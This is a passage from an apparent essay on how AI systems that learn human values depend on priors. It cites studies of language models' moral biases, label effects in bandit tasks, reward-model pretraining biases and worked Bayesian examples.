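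In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes candidate reward functions as computer code, and an evolutionary search looks for one that explains an expert's demonstrations. The model's suggestions work much like a prior, because a reward function that it never writes gets no weight. Excluding those functions makes the search manageable, but it conflicts with Russell's demand to give some probability to every logically possible preference.

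### The prior in the words

A designer who started with interchangeable tokens and then treated "this one is the child's recovery" as evidence had to supply a likelihood ratio of about 66 from her own opinion of parents. A language model gets something similar from its training text. Before training, its words are usually interchangeable, because the network's initial numbers for "child" and "pebble" come from the same random distribution. The text breaks this symmetry, since parents write about a child's recovery with relief and hardly anyone writes that way about a pebble. How the network generalises from the text to a new user still depends on how its designers built and trained it.

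Some of what the model learns is fairly abstract. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple linear method can detect "moral foundations", broad kinds of moral concern such as care and fairness, in a model's internal activity. This suggests that training on text can produce such categories without explicit moral instruction.

*Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) in effect tested whether language models treat labels as interchangeable. In one scenario, a model repeatedly chose among three fields with average yields of 75, 50 and 25. The fields' names were either random strings or descriptions such as "Productive Grassland" and "Arid Desert". The descriptions either matched the yields or had the names of the best and worst fields swapped. The table shows how much yield each model missed, where 0 means always choosing the best field and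 1 means always choosing the worst.

| Model | Fitting names | Random strings | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

A standard algorithm that ignores names scores 0.15. With fitting names, OLMo picked the best field almost every time. With swapped names, it kept choosing the field called "grassland", which now had desert-like yields. Trying each field once would have revealed the best, since each gave the same yield every time. Gemini wasn't misled in this task, but when it recommended clothes to users, its score worsened from 0.07 with fitting names to 0.56 with swapped ones. These are averages of only ten runs each. They show why a designer might want a prior that uses labels, and how much harm that prior can do if a system holds it too firmly.

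### Whose values?

A model's training text is not a fair sample of humanity. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* cites research showing that mostly English text can skew models towards the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and that the bias may persist in models trained on several languages.

Models can also differ from the people in one of those societies. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gave models 116 short moral scenarios that a nationally representative sample of Americans had already judged. Most models gave care and fairness more weight relative to authority, loyalty and sanctity than the Americans did. The larger and more capable models from each provider were further from the human answers, so greater capability doesn't necessarily make a model more representative.

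Agreement on familiar cases may also fail to carry over to new ones. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that four older models matched people's moral judgements on 30 known scenarios, but diverged when small changes in wording altered the meaning. People thought it much worse to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, while the models largely rated the two alike. For a value learner, such a failure would be most dangerous in situations that look familiar but differ in an important detail.

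### The prior at the top

Whether a designer uses surveys or text, something has to come before the data. In the first calculation, it was the even spread over θ. We can see how much this choice matters by describing a prior over θ as a number of imaginary earlier users, a who ranked A above B and b who ranked B above A. If n real users follow, and k of them rank A above B, the next user does so with probability

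(a + k) / (a + b + n)

The even spread corresponds to one imaginary user of each kind.

| Imaginary users (a and b) | No data | 9 of 10 | 90 of 100 | 900 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 50% | 83% | 89% | 90% |
| 50 and 50 | 50% | 54% | 70% | 86% |
| 1 and 99 | 1% | 9% | 46% | 82% |
| θ fixed at 1/2 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With enough data, the first three rows converge, but the last stays the same because its prior puts all its probability on a single value of θ.

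The designer could try to learn a and b too. If people are nearly unanimous on most other questions, the system could expect the same on this one. But a and b would then need their own prior, and if the parameters of that prior were also learned, they would need one too. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues mention adding a level to their own model, where the norms of different groups could vary according to a "universal prior". They call their choices of priors "at most provisional commitments". Each new level can draw on more data, so the choice of prior at the top will often matter less, but the designer still has to make it.

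Data can also take a long time to overcome a starting point. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied reward models, which score possible answers to a prompt. Developers train these models on people's choices between pairs of answers, but usually start from an existing language model. Reward models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high ranks to words about achievement and independence, such as "success" and "freedom", while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love".

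Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on identical data. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the Llama and Gemma versions narrowed early in training and then levelled off. It took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to reduce the gap substantially, and a model built on Qwen still differed from both after that many. This kind of training doesn't follow Bayes' rule, so the starting model is a prior only by analogy. Most preference pairs presumably concern ordinary requests and provide little evidence about whether freedom matters more than love, which would help explain why so many were needed.

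More data won't help if they don't bear on the question. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who always chooses doctors who explain the options carefully, all of whom happen to be family doctors. An assistant that sees only these choices can't tell whether she wants careful explanations or family doctors. The benchmark presents many cases like this, in which a user's past choices fit both a moral value and a superficial preference, and then separates the two.

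Nine models released in 2024 and 2025 followed the moral value only 30% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The rate was practically the same whether they were given five, twenty or forty examples. Since both explanations fit every example equally well, the result reflects the models' priors. Ashkinaze and colleagues call this perfect overlap between the explanations a worst case, and grant that the moral value isn't always the more reasonable prediction. But explicitly telling the models to follow the underlying value raised the rate only to 33%.

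Observing more parents wouldn't rule out the theory that parents want their children to stay ill but choose the actions least likely to keep them ill, because that theory fits the choices of a billion parents as well as those of one.

### When a majority is mistaken

A prior based on the population also reflects the population's mistakes. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of a person who smokes only because she wrongly believes that it hardly affects her health. If 90 of 100 earlier users smoked for this reason, a system that counted only their choices would predict that the next user wants cigarettes. It couldn't distinguish them from 90 people who knew the risks and smoked anyway. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether a system should help people get what they want or what they would want with accurate beliefs.

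Moral views can persist in the same way. In another simulation by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, agents began by caring mainly about their kin and their own group, and each new generation learned its values from the one before. When learners only adopted the values of people they cared about, the society's values hardly changed. In a second version, learners also adjusted their principles to fit their personal attachments. When a quarter of them became attached to a random person, often an outsider, concern for people in general became dominant after three generations. When the attachments were mostly to people they met often, the change took around ten generations.

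A system that copies the average values of its users resembles the learners in the first version. This is a defect if the system is meant to find what is truly good, though not if it only aims to predict what users want. If its designers had built it in the simulated society's first generation, it would have learned to neglect outsiders, and more data from that generation would have made it more confident.

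### Answerable to evidence, but not unique

A prior learned from people isn't objective, because two designers with the same data can start from different top-level assumptions. But evidence still constrains them, since they can test their priors on people whose choices the system hasn't yet seen.

Suppose 90 of the next hundred users also rank A above B. We can score each prior's predictions after the first hundred users by their log-loss. This is the average of −ln p over the new users, where p is the probability that the system gave to each user's actual ranking. Lower scores are better.

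- The even spread over θ scores 0.325.
- The even spread over the shares of all six rankings scores 0.328.
- Fixing θ at 1/2 scores 0.693.
- Starting with 1 and 99 imaginary users scores 0.769.

The designers now have a good reason to reject the last two priors, but almost no reason to prefer the first to the second. For most decisions about A and B, they wouldn't need to choose between those two, because both give nearly the same probability.

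Designers can test priors from language models the same way. Arcanjo and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with seven models. On the Swiss travel data, all but one came within two percentage points of the original model's accuracy. The exception, Gemma-3-12B, gave implausibly large sums of money, and its log-loss was worse than the uninformed prior's on two of the three datasets they tried. A designer can discard that prior without proving that any other is uniquely correct.

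The test works only where people have already made the relevant choices. Suppose a system could offer the user a drug that would let her live for 300 years. Two priors might predict every choice in every existing dataset equally well and still give different answers about whether she would want it. How much she cares about her health, and about whether her family could take the drug too, would provide some evidence. But if the priors differ on how much she would value such a long life for its own sake, no existing record of choices can show which is more accurate. The system may have to decide whether to develop the drug before anyone has faced the choice.
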